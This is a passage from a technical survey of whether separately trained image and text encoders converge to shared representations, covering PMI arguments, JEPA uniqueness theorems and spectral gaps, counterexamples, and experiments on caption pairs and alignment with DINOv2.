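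With InfoNCE, the learner can choose such a constant. With the simpler loss, the constant is log [p / (1 − p)], which reaches 0.35 only if at least 59% of the training pairs are positive, and practitioners usually use more negatives than positives. *Contrastive Learning as Kernel Approximation* (2023) points out that word2vec avoids this difficulty because it has two separate sets of vectors. With two sets, long enough vectors can reproduce any table, but the vectors can again be stretched. A single encoder fixes the distances but can represent only some tables.

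For some worlds no constant works. Suppose blue cars often appear near both red cars and dogs, but red cars and dogs hardly ever appear near each other. Let the red–blue and blue–dog probabilities be 0.1 each way and the red–dog probability 0.001 each way, with each scene still making up a third of events and red–red equal to dog–dog. The distance formula then gives 1.06 between the blue car and each of the other two, and 3.30 between the red car and the dog. No three points can be arranged like this, because two points that are each 1.06 from a third can be at most 2.12 apart.

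Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists if the world is smooth enough, meaning that all pairs of different events have nearly equal PMI and every event co-occurs with itself far more often than by chance. With N events, the ratio of each event's self-co-occurrence to chance must be at least e^(Nδ) ρ, where ρ is the lowest ratio to chance among pairs of different events and δ is the spread of their PMI values. In the three-scene world this minimum is 27 × 0.3 = 8.1, but the self-co-occurrence ratio of an event with probability 1/3 cannot exceed 3. A suitable constant still exists in that world, so the condition is not necessary.

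The requirement also becomes very strict in larger worlds. With 1,000 equally common events and a lowest ratio of 0.5, the ratios for all pairs of different events would have to lie within about 0.8% of each other, which leaves almost no structure to find by comparing nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues expect that the requirement can be relaxed, since convergence doesn't need an exact representation.

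The length of the vectors sets another limit. *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) shows that encoders that output vectors with K entries can represent the optimal score exactly if the PMI table has rank K, meaning that all its rows can be built from K patterns. A table of a billion events could have rank one billion. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* notes that vectors used in practice have at most about 4,096 entries, so the table would have to be approximately low-rank for the equation to hold even roughly.

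The argument could still hold, because both learners would still be approximating the same table. If they use the same loss and the same vector length, they have the same set of best approximations, and they would agree whenever the best approximation is unique up to a rotation. But that uniqueness no longer follows from the PMI equation, so it needs a separate proof.

### Other contrastive losses

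The equation is also specific to the loss. *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (2022) studies a kernel that contains the ratio to chance rather than its logarithm. A learner trained with the spectral contrastive loss fits this ratio. In the three-scene world, its squared distances would be 1.8 between the cars and 3.6 from either car to the dog. The cars remain nearest neighbours, but the larger squared distance is 2 times the smaller one, compared with 2.8 times for the PMI learner. Shi and colleagues prove, for a more general though still idealised model, that the two losses produce the same order of distances but different proportions.

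Many contrastive methods replace the inner product with cosine similarity, including SimCLR, which Huh and colleagues cite as an example. Every item then has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself. In the PMI table for the three scenes, the diagonal entries are 0.59 for each car and 0.88 for the dog. Because these values differ, adding a constant or rescaling cannot make the table match the cosine similarities.

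*A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) concludes more broadly that good representations don't need to capture PMI at all. It cites as strong evidence that the cosine version works better in practice, even though cosine similarity cannot go below −1 and PMI can go down to minus infinity. This conclusion may be too strong, because approximating the PMI table could still be what makes representations useful, but the evidence does count against an exact match with PMI.

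SimCLR also makes its positive pairs from two altered copies of one image, produced for example by cropping and recolouring, rather than from two events that happen close together. If copies of different images never coincide, the PMI between any two different images is minus infinity, which finite vectors can't produce. Shi and colleagues prove a related result for finite training sets: if two views of an image are each other's only positive partners, and other images serve as negatives, the loss has no positive definite minimiser at any temperature. When copies of different images never coincide, the PMI table doesn't show whether a cat is more like a dog or a bus. Any such similarity in a trained model must come from overlap between altered copies or from the network itself.

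### The models in the experiment

Every language model in Huh and colleagues' cross-modal experiment was a next-token predictor, which is not the kind of learner in the proof, so the proof did not apply to any of the pairs they compared. They tested the PMI equation on real data only in a small study of colour.

Next-token predictors do have a connection to PMI. Balestriero and LeCun write their optimum as

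h(c)·w_v = log p(v | c) + b(c)

where h(c) is the vector for the context c, w_v is the vector for the token v, and b(c) is an offset. Since log p(v | c) equals PMI(c, v) + log p(v), the score contains the PMI between a context and its next token. However, contexts and tokens have separate vectors, so the optimum determines h only up to an invertible linear map, as in Roeder and colleagues' theorem. The experiments compare h(c)·h(c′) for two captions, and the loss places no direct constraint on that product.

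A language model can still be used to calculate the PMI between two whole texts. *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026) uses the identity PMI(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y), so one could compare the probability that a model gives to a sentence with and without another sentence before it. A good language model's output probabilities therefore contain the relevant statistics, but this doesn't show that the model arranges its internal vectors to match them.

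Huh and colleagues averaged each layer's vectors over all the tokens of a caption, because the last token's vector alone "did not show any strong alignment signal". But the model uses the last token's vector in the final layer to predict the next token, so that vector is the only one that the formula for the optimum describes for the caption as a whole. This suggests that the match lies in something other than the vector the formula describes.

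The vision models are no closer to the learner that the argument assumes. Masked autoencoders fill in hidden patches of an image, which Balestriero and LeCun count as only implicitly matching the hidden part to the visible part. DINOv2 does learn from positive pairs, but these are crops of a single photograph. Huh and colleagues allow events to be laid out in space instead of time, so the crops could be treated as co-occurring events. But the events would then be patches of a picture, and a caption is not a one-to-one observation of a patch.

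*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a competing explanation for language models that doesn't use PMI. It assumes that each sentence is generated from a hidden tree. Two languages share the upper levels of the tree, which hold the content, and differ in the lower levels, which hold the words and local grammar. The best possible next-token predictor works up the tree from the words so far to compute probabilities for the content, then works back down to predict the next word. If successive layers of a network carry out successive steps of this computation, the middle layers of two models represent probabilities for the same content, and translated sentences have similar neighbours there.

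Doshi and colleagues trained small transformers separately on two artificial languages of this kind. The similarity between the transformers was low near the input and output and highest in the middle layers, as their theory predicts. It was never perfect, because the middle layers must also keep details of the particular language to predict the next word. This account fits next-token predictors much better than the PMI argument does, and Doshi and colleagues suggest that images and captions share upper levels in the same way. But they leave joint-embedding methods, which train an encoder to give positive pairs similar vectors, for future work. DINOv2 is one of these methods, so when LLaMA is compared with DINOv2, their theory covers only LLaMA.

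## Can separately trained image and text encoders be proved to agree?

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun proved a theorem about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which belong to the same broad family of methods as DINOv2. A JEPA's encoder could make the vectors of positive pairs similar by giving every input the same vector, so the loss also contains an anti-collapse term that keeps the vectors spread out.

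### One loss for images and text

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states z, which occur with probabilities p(z). In each modality, a rendering function g turns a state into an observation x = g(z). As in the PMI argument, the function is one-to-one (injective), so a picture or a text determines its state completely. The loss of an encoder f is

L(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), f(x′)) ] + Ω(f)

where x and x′ form a positive pair, ℓ measures how far apart their vectors are, and Ω is the anti-collapse term. Ω may depend on how the vectors are distributed overall, but not on which input has which vector.

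Rendering a state z and encoding the resulting image gives the vector h(z) = f(g(z)). If the images x and x′ in a positive pair are rendered from states z and z′, then ℓ(f(x), f(x′)) = ℓ(h(z), h(z′)), so the image encoder's loss can be written in terms of functions of the state, without the pixels. Because g is injective, an encoder could in principle recover the state from the image and then apply any function to it, so h can be any function of the state. The same holds for text.

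Now let π be the distribution of the pairs of states behind the positive pairs, and suppose that images and text share it. Both encoders then minimise the same loss over the same functions. Suppose also that all minimisers of this loss are rotations of a single function h\*. The image encoder then computes Q₁h\*(z) and the text encoder Q₂h\*(z), for some rotations Q₁ and Q₂, and so

f_image(g_image(z)) = Q₁Q₂ᵀ f_text(g_text(z)) for every state z

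One rotation connects the two encoders at every state, so their mutual nearest-neighbour score is 1. The argument works for any number of modalities.

The algebra is easy because the premises already contain most of the result. Like the PMI argument, the theorem assumes one-to-one observation and shared pair statistics. It also assumes uniqueness, which needs a separate proof for each loss. Unlike the PMI argument, it doesn't need a contrastive loss or vectors long enough to hold a table of PMI values.

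### The spectral gap

Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for a JEPA with whitened vectors. Whitening means that every entry of the vector has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, and that different entries are uncorrelated. Among all whitened encoders, the optimum has the smallest average squared distance between the members of a positive pair. What it looks like depends on the matrix

K(z, z′) = π(z, z′) / √(p(z) p(z′))

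which they call the world kernel. It describes the training pairs and not the similarities inside a model, so "pair matrix" is a less confusing name. In the world of a red car, a blue car and a dog, each entry is three times the probability of the pair:

| | Red car | Blue car | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Blue car | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The eigenvalues are 1, 0.7 and 0.3. The function that gives every scene the same value has eigenvalue 1, but the mean-zero condition rules it out. The contrast between the dog and the cars has eigenvalue 0.7, and the contrast between red and blue has 0.3.

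For an encoder with a single entry, the loss is 2 − 2E[h(z)h(z′)]. The best encoder is thus the one whose values correlate most strongly between the members of a pair, and the eigenvalues are those correlations:

| What the encoder separates | Red car | Blue car | Dog | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog from the cars | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 | 0.6 |
| Red from blue | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 | 1.4 |

The optimum separates the dog from the cars. The only other optimum has all the signs flipped, and a sign flip is the only nontrivial rotation in one dimension.

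In general, let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues after the trivial 1. An optimal encoder with k entries uses the eigenvectors of the k largest, and it is unique up to rotation if the spectral gap, μₖ − μₖ₊₁, is positive. Here, k = 1 and the gap is 0.4. If the gap were zero, separating the dog from the cars would be as good as separating red from blue, and an image encoder and a text encoder could learn different features.

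An encoder with two entries also has a unique optimum in this world, but only because two whitened entries cover every possible contrast between three scenes, so the pair statistics no longer matter. The three scenes are then all 2.45 apart, and the dog is as close to the red car as the blue car is. Two such encoders would agree perfectly on an arrangement that contains no information about which scenes are alike.

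### Pairs that show the same state

Balestriero and LeCun describe good positive pairs as two observations of one scene, such as two captions of the same photograph. Li (2026) pointed out in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that such pairs eliminate the gap. If every observation determines its state, two observations of one scene always have the same state (z = z′), so the pair matrix is the identity and all its eigenvalues are 1.

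In the three-scene world, a pair would then always consist of two red cars, two blue cars or two dogs. Any encoder that depends only on the scene has a prediction loss of zero. An image encoder could separate the dog from the cars, a text encoder could separate the red car from the blue one, and both would be optimal. Their outputs are uncorrelated, so their mean squared difference is 2 even if the sign of one output is flipped, the same as for two unrelated encoders.

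When the world has more states, optimal encoders can differ by much more than a rotation. For 60 states and vectors of 8 entries, Li calculates that the optimal encoders form a space of 8 × 59 − 36 = 436 dimensions, while the rotations of any one encoder form a space of only 28. Li also proves that when vectors have k entries and there are at least 2k + 1 states, two optimal encoders can have a mean squared difference of 2k, the largest possible value, even after the best rotation. The optimal encoder is unique up to rotation only if its vectors have one entry fewer than there are states, which is the uninteresting case described above.

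The theorem assumes uniqueness and doesn't claim it for every choice of pairs, so it isn't false. Its formal version also allows π to be any symmetric distribution, so a positive pair may consist of different but related states, such as a red car and a blue car. A gap can then exist, and Li accepts that the theorem isn't vacuous in that case, though it depends on a uniqueness assumption that the experiments don't establish.

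This seems to me the only useful reading, but it is much less simple than "two observations of one scene". Someone has to decide which different states count as related, and images and text have to relate them in the same way. The PMI argument has the same difficulty with its shared table of co-occurrences.

Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge this limit in a follow-up, *Platonic Reasoning* (2026). They write that pairs reproducing exactly the same state have no gap, which leaves the JEPA "free among functions of the state". The paper explicitly assumes a gap. It also proposes obtaining text pairs that join related states by having a language model write a new description of the scene behind a text, inventing unstated details such as colours.

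Real captions may avoid the problem because they aren't one-to-one. "A dog on a beach" fits many photographs, so two captions of one photograph indirectly link it to others. Li proves that same-state pairs can then have unequal eigenvalues, so a text encoder may have a unique optimum. But that optimum would depend on the information in captions, and images contain different information. Losing information can therefore make the optimum unique within one modality while invalidating the step that reduced the two losses to one.

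When several solutions minimize the loss, training could also determine which one a network reaches. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang prove that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, brings two networks made only of linear layers to the same representation up to a rotation, even though most of the networks with the lowest loss don't match. Nobody has proved anything similar for JEPAs.

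### Pairs that differ between images and text

Even with a gap, the theorem needs images and text to have exactly the same π. Balestriero and LeCun bound the disagreement when the pair matrices K₁ and K₂ differ but each state is equally common in both modalities. After the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between the two encoders' vectors is at most

2√2 · min( √k ‖K₁ − K₂‖, ‖K₁ − K₂‖_F ) / (μₖ − μₖ₊₁)

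Here ‖K₁ − K₂‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of K₁ − K₂, and ‖K₁ − K₂‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The disagreement is small if the mismatch is small compared with the gap.

Suppose again that writers rarely mention a red car and a blue car together, so that the red–blue probability in text is 0.02 instead of 0.1. The contrast between red and blue then has eigenvalue 0.78 in text, which puts it above the contrast between the dog and the cars, still at 0.7. A text encoder with one entry now separates red from blue, while the image encoder still separates the dog from the cars, so they don't agree at all. The pair matrices differ by 0.48, which is more than the gap of 0.4. The bound is 3.4, which guarantees nothing here because even unrelated encoders are only 1.41 apart.

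If the red–blue probability falls only to 0.08, the mismatch is 0.12 and the bound is 0.85. But the true distance is zero, because the dog is still the most important feature in both modalities. The bound is generally loose, and in Balestriero and LeCun's 300 simulated pairs of worlds, the distance never exceeded 18% of the bound.

The bound is unlikely to help much for real encoders, whose vectors have hundreds of entries, because eigenvalues so far down the list probably lie close together. It more plausibly explains agreement on a few leading features. When Balestriero and LeCun compared image and caption vectors after the best rotation, the correlation was 0.70 along the leading direction of the text vectors and fell to about 0.1 by the sixtieth. They add that noise in the weaker directions would produce the same pattern.

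### The cost of encoding wording

Balestriero and LeCun write an observation as x = g(z, v), where z is the state and the nuisance v contains details specific to one modality, such as a caption's wording or a photograph's viewpoint. They assume v is independent of the state and of the other modality's nuisance. Each member of a good pair has a newly drawn v, so the optimal encoder ignores v if there is a gap. The members of a bad pair share v because they are corrupted copies of one observation, such as two maskings of a caption.

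An encoder that stores wording pays for it in alignment. For each state, average its vectors over all the wordings, and let C be the covariance matrix of these averages. Then define

ρ = tr(C^½) / k

This is 1 if the vectors depend only on the state, and 0 if they contain nothing about it. For an image encoder f₁ and a text encoder f₂, both whitened,

min over rotations Q of E‖f₁ − Q f₂‖² ≥ 2k (1 − min(ρ₁, ρ₂))

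An entry that stores only wording can't correlate with any output of the image encoder, because wording is independent of everything in the picture except the scene. No rotation changes that. If two of a text encoder's eight entries store wording, ρ is 0.75 and the squared error is at least 4 out of a possible 16.

Whether bad pairs lead to this depends on what the corruption preserves. Suppose that after masking, three features of the scene have correlations of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6 between the two copies of a caption, and one feature of the wording has a correlation of 0.9. An encoder with three entries keeps whatever correlates best. It takes the strongest scene feature, then the wording feature, and then the product of the two, whose correlation is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Two of the three entries are then unrelated to anything an image encoder can output, so the squared error is at least 4 out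 of 6.

Li notes that this bound needs no spectral gap, so the same-state objection leaves it standing. But it can only show that alignment is poor, never that it is good. If both encoders ignore wording, the bound is zero, and yet one may separate the dog from the cars while the other separates red from blue. An identity in the follow-up by Balestriero and LeCun makes the missing part visible:

E‖f₁ − Q f₂‖² = N(f₁) + N(f₂) + E‖a₁(z) − Q a₂(z)‖²

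N is the variance from nuisance, and a₁ and a₂ are the vectors averaged over that nuisance. The last term remains even after all the nuisance is removed. It measures whether the encoders have learned the same features of the scene.

### Next-token prediction as a JEPA

The language models in the original comparison were not JEPAs. However, Balestriero and LeCun show that their loss has a similar form. If c is the text so far and y the next token, then

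−log p(y | c) = −h(c)·w_y + log Σ_v exp( h(c)·w_v )

The first term on the right pulls the context's vector towards the vector of the next token, so a context and its next token are a kind of positive pair. The sum over the vocabulary penalises contexts whose vectors point towards many tokens at once, so it acts as an anti-collapse term.

Pairs of text from the same document would be bad pairs, because both members share the author's wording and style. Contexts followed by the same token are also indirectly paired. Two descriptions of the same beach may have few next tokens in common, while the word "of" follows many unrelated contexts. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that this is why language models need so much text before they align with vision models.

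They acknowledge that this is an analogy. Their theorem about bad pairs assumes one whitened encoder for both members of a pair. A language model instead has separate vectors for contexts and tokens, and its optimum is unique only up to a linear map.

Wording is a nuisance for matching captions to pictures, but a language model needs it to predict the next word. *Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) demonstrates this in a tiny world with two scenes and two wordings, where the next token depends on both. A whitened JEPA represented the scene almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.0035. But a simple classifier that predicted the token from the JEPA's vectors had a loss of 0.674, compared with 0.387 for an encoder trained on next tokens. When the token depended only on the scene, the JEPA did slightly better. So a good language model can't simply discard wording, even with unlimited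 data.

### The experiments

To test whether the choice of pairs matters, Balestriero and LeCun trained four text encoders that differed in little else. They used Flickr30k, which has 29,000 training photographs with five human captions each. One JEPA learned from different captions of the same photograph, and another from masked parts of a single caption. The other two encoders learned to predict the next token, one in single captions and the other in two joined captions of the same photograph. Each encoder had 33 million parameters, and none was trained on images. They then used 1,000 test photographs to compare the text encoders with DINOv2 and with an image encoder trained from scratch on the Flickr30k photographs. The chance level for this comparison was 0.01.

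| Training of the text encoder | Score with their image encoder | Score with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different captions of one photograph | 0.062 | 0.232 |
| JEPA, masked parts of one caption | 0.047 | 0.132 |
| Next token, single captions | 0.042 | 0.122 |
| Next token, two captions joined | 0.043 | 0.132 |

In the control in the last row, adding information about which captions describe the same photograph barely helped next-token prediction, so the JEPA's advantage comes from how it uses that information.

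The five captions per photograph also allowed the researchers to estimate ρ, the measure of how far the vectors depend on the scene alone. They kept the 32 leading directions of each encoder, for which unrelated encoders would have a squared error of 64:

| Text encoder | ρ | Lower bound on the error | Measured error with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different captions | 0.804 | 12.6 | 33.5 |
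| JEPA, masked parts | 0.655 | 22.1 | 39.4 |
| Next token | 0.608 | 25.1 | 40.3 |

The order is as predicted. But even the best text encoder's error is more than half what it would be if the encoder were unrelated to DINOv2, and its sensitivity to wording guarantees only 12.6 of that error. The rest could come from visual details that DINOv2 stores, or from the two encoders having learned different features of the scene.

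Videos made it possible to vary both the image pairs and the text pairs. On MSR-VTT, a collection of short clips with 20 captions each, the image encoder learned from different frames of a clip or from crops of one frame, and the text encoder learned from different captions or from parts of one. The neighbour score was 0.067 when both encoders learned from the better pairs (different frames and different captions), 0.059 when only the text encoder did, 0.043 when only the image encoder did, and 0.039 when neither did. DINOv2, which also learned from crops, agreed more with the image encoder trained on crops (0.144) than with the one trained on frames (0.132). This fits the mismatch bound, since training on similar pairs gave more similar representations even though crops were supposedly the worse pairs.

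For the larger runs, Balestriero and LeCun used the texts of up to 940 million web images. Each image had three texts: the alt-text from its web page and two descriptions by an automatic captioner. A sample for the good JEPA was all three texts of one image. The scores below are for DINOv2 on the Wikipedia test of Huh and colleagues:

| Text model | Training samples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, texts of one image, 109M parameters | 21.6M | 0.109 |
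| JEPA, texts of one image, 109M parameters | 900M | 0.184 |
| Next token, 109M parameters | 900M | 0.111 |
| JEPA, masked copies of one text, 109M parameters | 900M | 0.088 |
| Llama-3-70B | – | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | – | 0.154 |

The JEPA reached the next-token model's score with about 42 times fewer samples, but only 14 times fewer tokens, because each of its samples contains three texts. The runs also used different learning rates and batch sizes, and the next-token model might have reached the same score sooner, since the researchers did not score its earlier checkpoints. For these reasons, Li declines to use the figure of 42 as quantitative support. The comparison after 900 million samples is fairer, and it shows a large difference.

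The score of 0.184 is an average over three runs. A fourth run, with twice the weight on the anti-collapse term, scored 0.121, below the scores of both large language models in the table. The researchers chose the weight for the later runs after seeing this result, so they tuned it on the benchmark. The average of all four runs is 0.168, still higher than Qwen2.5-72B's score.

The source of the texts is a more serious complication. The captioner uses CLIP to encode images, so its descriptions carry information from joint image–text training into the text encoder. Smaller runs without the captioner paired each alt-text with a paraphrase from a language model given only that text. The score was 0.060, compared with 0.055 for masked copies of the alt-text and 0.107 with the captioner's descriptions included.

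When the training texts were only the captioner's two descriptions of each of 50 million images, pairing different descriptions scored about the same on this benchmark (0.096) as pairing masked copies of one description (0.092). With alt-text added, pairs of different texts scored 0.125 and masked copies scored 0.063. Much of the benefit may therefore come from pairing a web author's text with a literal description of the picture. Such pairing is useful for building an aligned text encoder, but a benefit from it is weaker evidence that models trained on text alone converge with vision models.

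The follow-up by Balestriero and LeCun does not use the image captioner. The researchers trained a text JEPA of the same size on Wikipedia, using a language model to rewrite the texts and make the training pairs. It aligned with DINOv2 better than language models of up to 284 billion parameters. But the researchers chose the rewriting instruction that gave the best alignment with the vision model on a few hundred image–text pairs.

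Runs that mixed good and bad pairs give cleaner evidence that the pairs themselves matter. With bad pairs only, increasing the number of web images from 0.41 million to 50.9 million left the Wikipedia score at about 0.055. With good pairs only, the score rose from 0.090 to 0.115. Balestriero and LeCun also fitted a formula that uses the share of good pairs and the number of samples to predict how often an image's own caption is the nearest after a rotation. On 85 new runs, its typical error was 0.009, about the difference between two runs of the same recipe. It overestimated the results of much longer runs with good pairs.

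Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of the runs meets the theorem's premises. Captions lose information, training is finite, and most of the image encoders learned from crops, which are bad pairs under the paper's definition. The experiments test the looser prediction that text encoders align better with vision when their training pairs share a scene rather than wording, and that prediction held up well. Under the theorem, the encoders would agree up to a rotation and score 1, but the best text encoder on the Wikipedia test scored 0.184.

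### A loss without a unique optimum

The runs also use a different loss, LeJEPA, from the one for which uniqueness is proved. LeJEPA replaces strict whitening with a penalty that pushes the distribution of the vectors towards a Gaussian (a bell curve). Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness only for whitening, and note that a finite world can't match a Gaussian exactly. Xu proves that with a Gaussian penalty, uniqueness can fail even when there is a spectral gap.

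The simplest counterexample has two scenes with two wordings each, and an encoder that outputs a single number. The members of a positive pair show the same scene three times out of four, and their wordings are drawn independently at random. The eigenvalues are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, so a whitened JEPA would encode only the scene. But an encoder that ignores wording has at most two different outputs, and four points can fit a bell curve better than two. If the wordings of one scene receive 0.1 and 1.3 and those of the other −0.1 and −1.3, the better fit outweighs the extra distance between the members of positive pairs. The total loss is below 0.369, whereas every encoder that ignores wording has a loss above 0.417.

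Every optimal encoder in this world therefore stores some information about wording, which means it gives different outputs to the two wordings of at least one scene. Swapping those two outputs doesn't change the loss, because the wording in each pair is random, but the new encoder isn't a sign flip of the old one. So the optimum is not unique up to rotation, and an image encoder and a text encoder could both be optimal and still disagree.

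Xu's larger example keeps strict whitening and adds the Gaussian penalty. It has 513 scenes, two of which make up half of the data, and its vectors have 512 entries. An encoder that stores only wording has a loss of 1.27, which is lower than the 2.18 of an encoder that ignores wording. Again, every optimum contains some nuisance, and an image encoder and a text encoder can't agree exactly, even after the best rotation.

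However, Xu can guarantee only a tiny effect. At least 0.015% of the variance comes from nuisance, and the squared error between the modalities is at least 0.0003 per entry, compared with 2 for unrelated encoders. These are lower bounds, so the true values could be much larger. The world is also unusual. With many scenes of similar frequency, an encoder that ignores wording could probably come much closer to a Gaussian, and would gain less by storing wording. The counterexamples rule out a general uniqueness theorem for this kind of loss, but they don't show how much wording a real LeJEPA encoder keeps because of the penalty.

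## What happens when the training data carry different information?

The PMI argument and the JEPA theorem both assume that every caption fully determines its scene, but real captions leave things out. To see how this affects the PMI argument, suppose writers in the three-scene world never mention colour. They would write "car" for both the red car and the blue car, and still write "dog" for the dog.

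### Captions without colours

The pictures haven't changed, so the image encoder still places the two cars at a squared distance of log 4 (1.39) from each other and the dog at a squared distance of log 48 (3.87) from either car. The text encoder receives the same word for both cars, so it has to give them the same vector, which makes their distance in text 0.

The distance to the dog changes too. Adding up the scene pairs that produce the same pair of words gives a new table:

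| Ordered pair of words | Probability | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|
| car–car | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 1.35 |
| car–dog, or dog–car | 1/30 + 1/30 = 1/15 | 0.3 |
| dog–dog | 4/15 | 2.4 |

The squared distance from car to dog is now log (0.6 × 4/15 / (1/15)²) = log 36, or 3.58. The change comes from the car–car entry. A red car occurs near a red car 1.8 times as often as by chance, but near a blue car only 0.9 times as often, and the word "car" averages the two. Leaving out the colour of cars therefore also changes the dog's distance from the car, even though the captions describe the dog perfectly.

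Scale doesn't help, because a larger text encoder still receives the same word for both cars, and more text only brings its estimate closer to log 36. The shared word also lowers the neighbour score. In a test collection with 11 pictures of each car, the ten nearest images to a red car are the ten other red cars. All the cars have the same caption, so the text encoder's ten neighbours are an arbitrary choice from the 21 other cars, and on average only 4.8 of them are red. The score for these cars is therefore about 0.48, however good the two encoders are.

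Real language models are trained on plenty of text that mentions the colours of cars, so they can represent "a red car" and "a blue car" differently. The distinction disappears only when a test caption omits the colour, and a more detailed caption would restore it. A more detailed caption would not help a model whose training text never contained the distinction.

Pictures also omit information that language can express. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph.

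### A cap set by shared information

Huh and colleagues accept that models can't converge fully if their inputs contain fundamentally different information. They suggest a weaker hypothesis, in which alignment rises only to a cap that depends on each model's capacity and on the mutual information between the inputs, which measures how much one input reveals about the other. They offer this as a starting point and don't derive a formula.

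How much alignment survives depends on which distinctions the captions lose, so mutual information alone can't determine it. In the three-scene world, a picture contains log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of information about the scene, and a caption without colours shares 0.92 of them. With one picture and one caption per scene, the CKA between the two optimal encoders is still 0.96, because the captions preserve the large difference between cars and dogs. If the captions instead say only "red" or "not red", they again share 0.92 bits with the pictures, but the caption encoder maps the blue car and the dog to the same point, and the CKA is 0.45.

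Huh and colleagues add that the cap may not matter in practice. Their example is CLIP, which does well on many purely visual tasks even though its training objective rewards only the information that images and captions share. CLIP's performance is good evidence that shared information is useful, but it doesn't show that separately trained models would keep only that information.

They also ran a preliminary test in which they had a language model summarise very detailed photograph captions at several lengths, then measured alignment at each length. Language models aligned better with vision models when the captions were denser. Herbst and colleagues ran a similar test on another collection, shortening its captions to between 10% and 75% of their original length. Alignment fell, but the ranking of the model pairs hardly changed. Better language models still tended to align better with vision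 models. The correlation between alignment and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.66 with the full captions and 0.59 with the shortest.

Missing detail does not seem to be the only obstacle, because longer captions stop raising alignment before it reaches the level of two vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested machine-written captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. The alignment between language and vision models reached 83% to 92% of the level between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% when measured by the rank correlation between the two models' lists of pairwise distances, which weighs fine differences more heavily.

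Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model organise fine detail differently, in addition to any effect of missing information. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the two causes. Even a 500-word description fits many different photographs, and averaging a model's vectors over 500 words may blur the details that the later words add. Koepke and colleagues leave open whether a text of practical length could ever describe an image without loss. Any single caption is also a noisy sample of what people would write about a picture, and *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) finds that averaging several captions raises the measured alignment.

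### When better models stop becoming more alike

All these tests change the captions shown to finished models. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, also changed the data that the models learned from. They built pairs of artificial inputs,

X₁ = (x_r, x_u₁) and X₂ = φ(x_r, x_u₂)

The features x_r appear in both inputs, while x_u₁ and x_u₂ each appear in only one. The invertible neural network φ scrambles the second input without losing information. A label depends on a fixed number of features, U of which come from x_u₁ and x_u₂. The researchers trained a separate encoder on each input and compared the two with CKA. The first encoder had one layer, and the second had between one and ten.

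When there was little unique information, a deeper second encoder could undo the scrambling, and alignment improved. This supports what Huh and colleagues proposed about capacity. But as U increased, the highest alignment of any pair fell, and extra depth no longer reliably raised alignment. When the label depended only on shared features, encoders that performed better were more alike. As U increased, the median correlation between alignment and performance fell towards zero, and above U = 3 the correlation was negative in some runs. Deeper encoders still performed better at every value of U, even when they didn't become more similar.

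U determines which features the label depends on, but the inputs contain the same shared block at every value of U. The mutual information between the inputs therefore stays constant, so the fall in alignment must come from training that rewards unshared features, not from a lower cap. Encoders can learn different representations even when their inputs have a lot of information in common.

The researchers then used the models and Wikipedia captions from Huh and colleagues' experiment, deleting a percentage of the characters in each caption and replacing the same percentage of pixels in each image with noise. Alignment with DINOv2 fell as the percentage rose. At 5%, better language models still aligned better with DINOv2. At 25% and 45%, this correlation disappeared, and small BLOOM models had the best language scores.

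This is weaker evidence about unique information than the artificial data provide. The models had already finished training, and deleting characters damages a caption without adding any information that the picture lacks. The result shows that the trend depends on clean inputs, but it doesn't show that the trend depends on what the training data have in common.

Tests on real datasets with several modalities fit the artificial results better. The researchers trained transformers of different depths and calculated the correlation between performance and alignment. For images of digits paired with recordings of spoken digits, where both inputs identify the same digit, the correlations were 0.94 for the image models and 0.97 for the audio models. For four video datasets about emotion, sentiment, humour and sarcasm, the 24 correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.53, and 13 were negative. A sarcastic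 remark may depend on a tone of voice that the transcript doesn't contain. *To Align or Not to Align* (2025) similarly finds that when models are forced to align and unique information dominates, stronger pressure to align keeps raising the alignment scores without improving performance.

### What paired training data guarantee

Identifiability theory has its own way of handling inputs that share only part of their information. Its theorems ask whether a learner can recover the shared part. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied pairs made from a picture and an altered copy of it. They divide the hidden variables behind a picture into content, which the alteration preserves, and style, which it may change. The same function f produces both pictures:

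x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃)

Several kinds of self-supervised learning provably recover the content up to an invertible map. The proof allows content and style to depend on each other, but it requires f to be smooth and invertible.

Images and text need two different functions. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, added these, along with variables m₁ and m₂ that affect only one modality:

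x₁ = f₁(c, s, m₁) and x₂ = f₂(c, s̃, m₂)

Each function must be invertible, so a text determines all of its own variables, but it need not contain everything in the picture. Two encoders g₁ and g₂ minimise

E‖g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂)‖ − ½ [H(g₁(x₁)) + H(g₂(x₂))]

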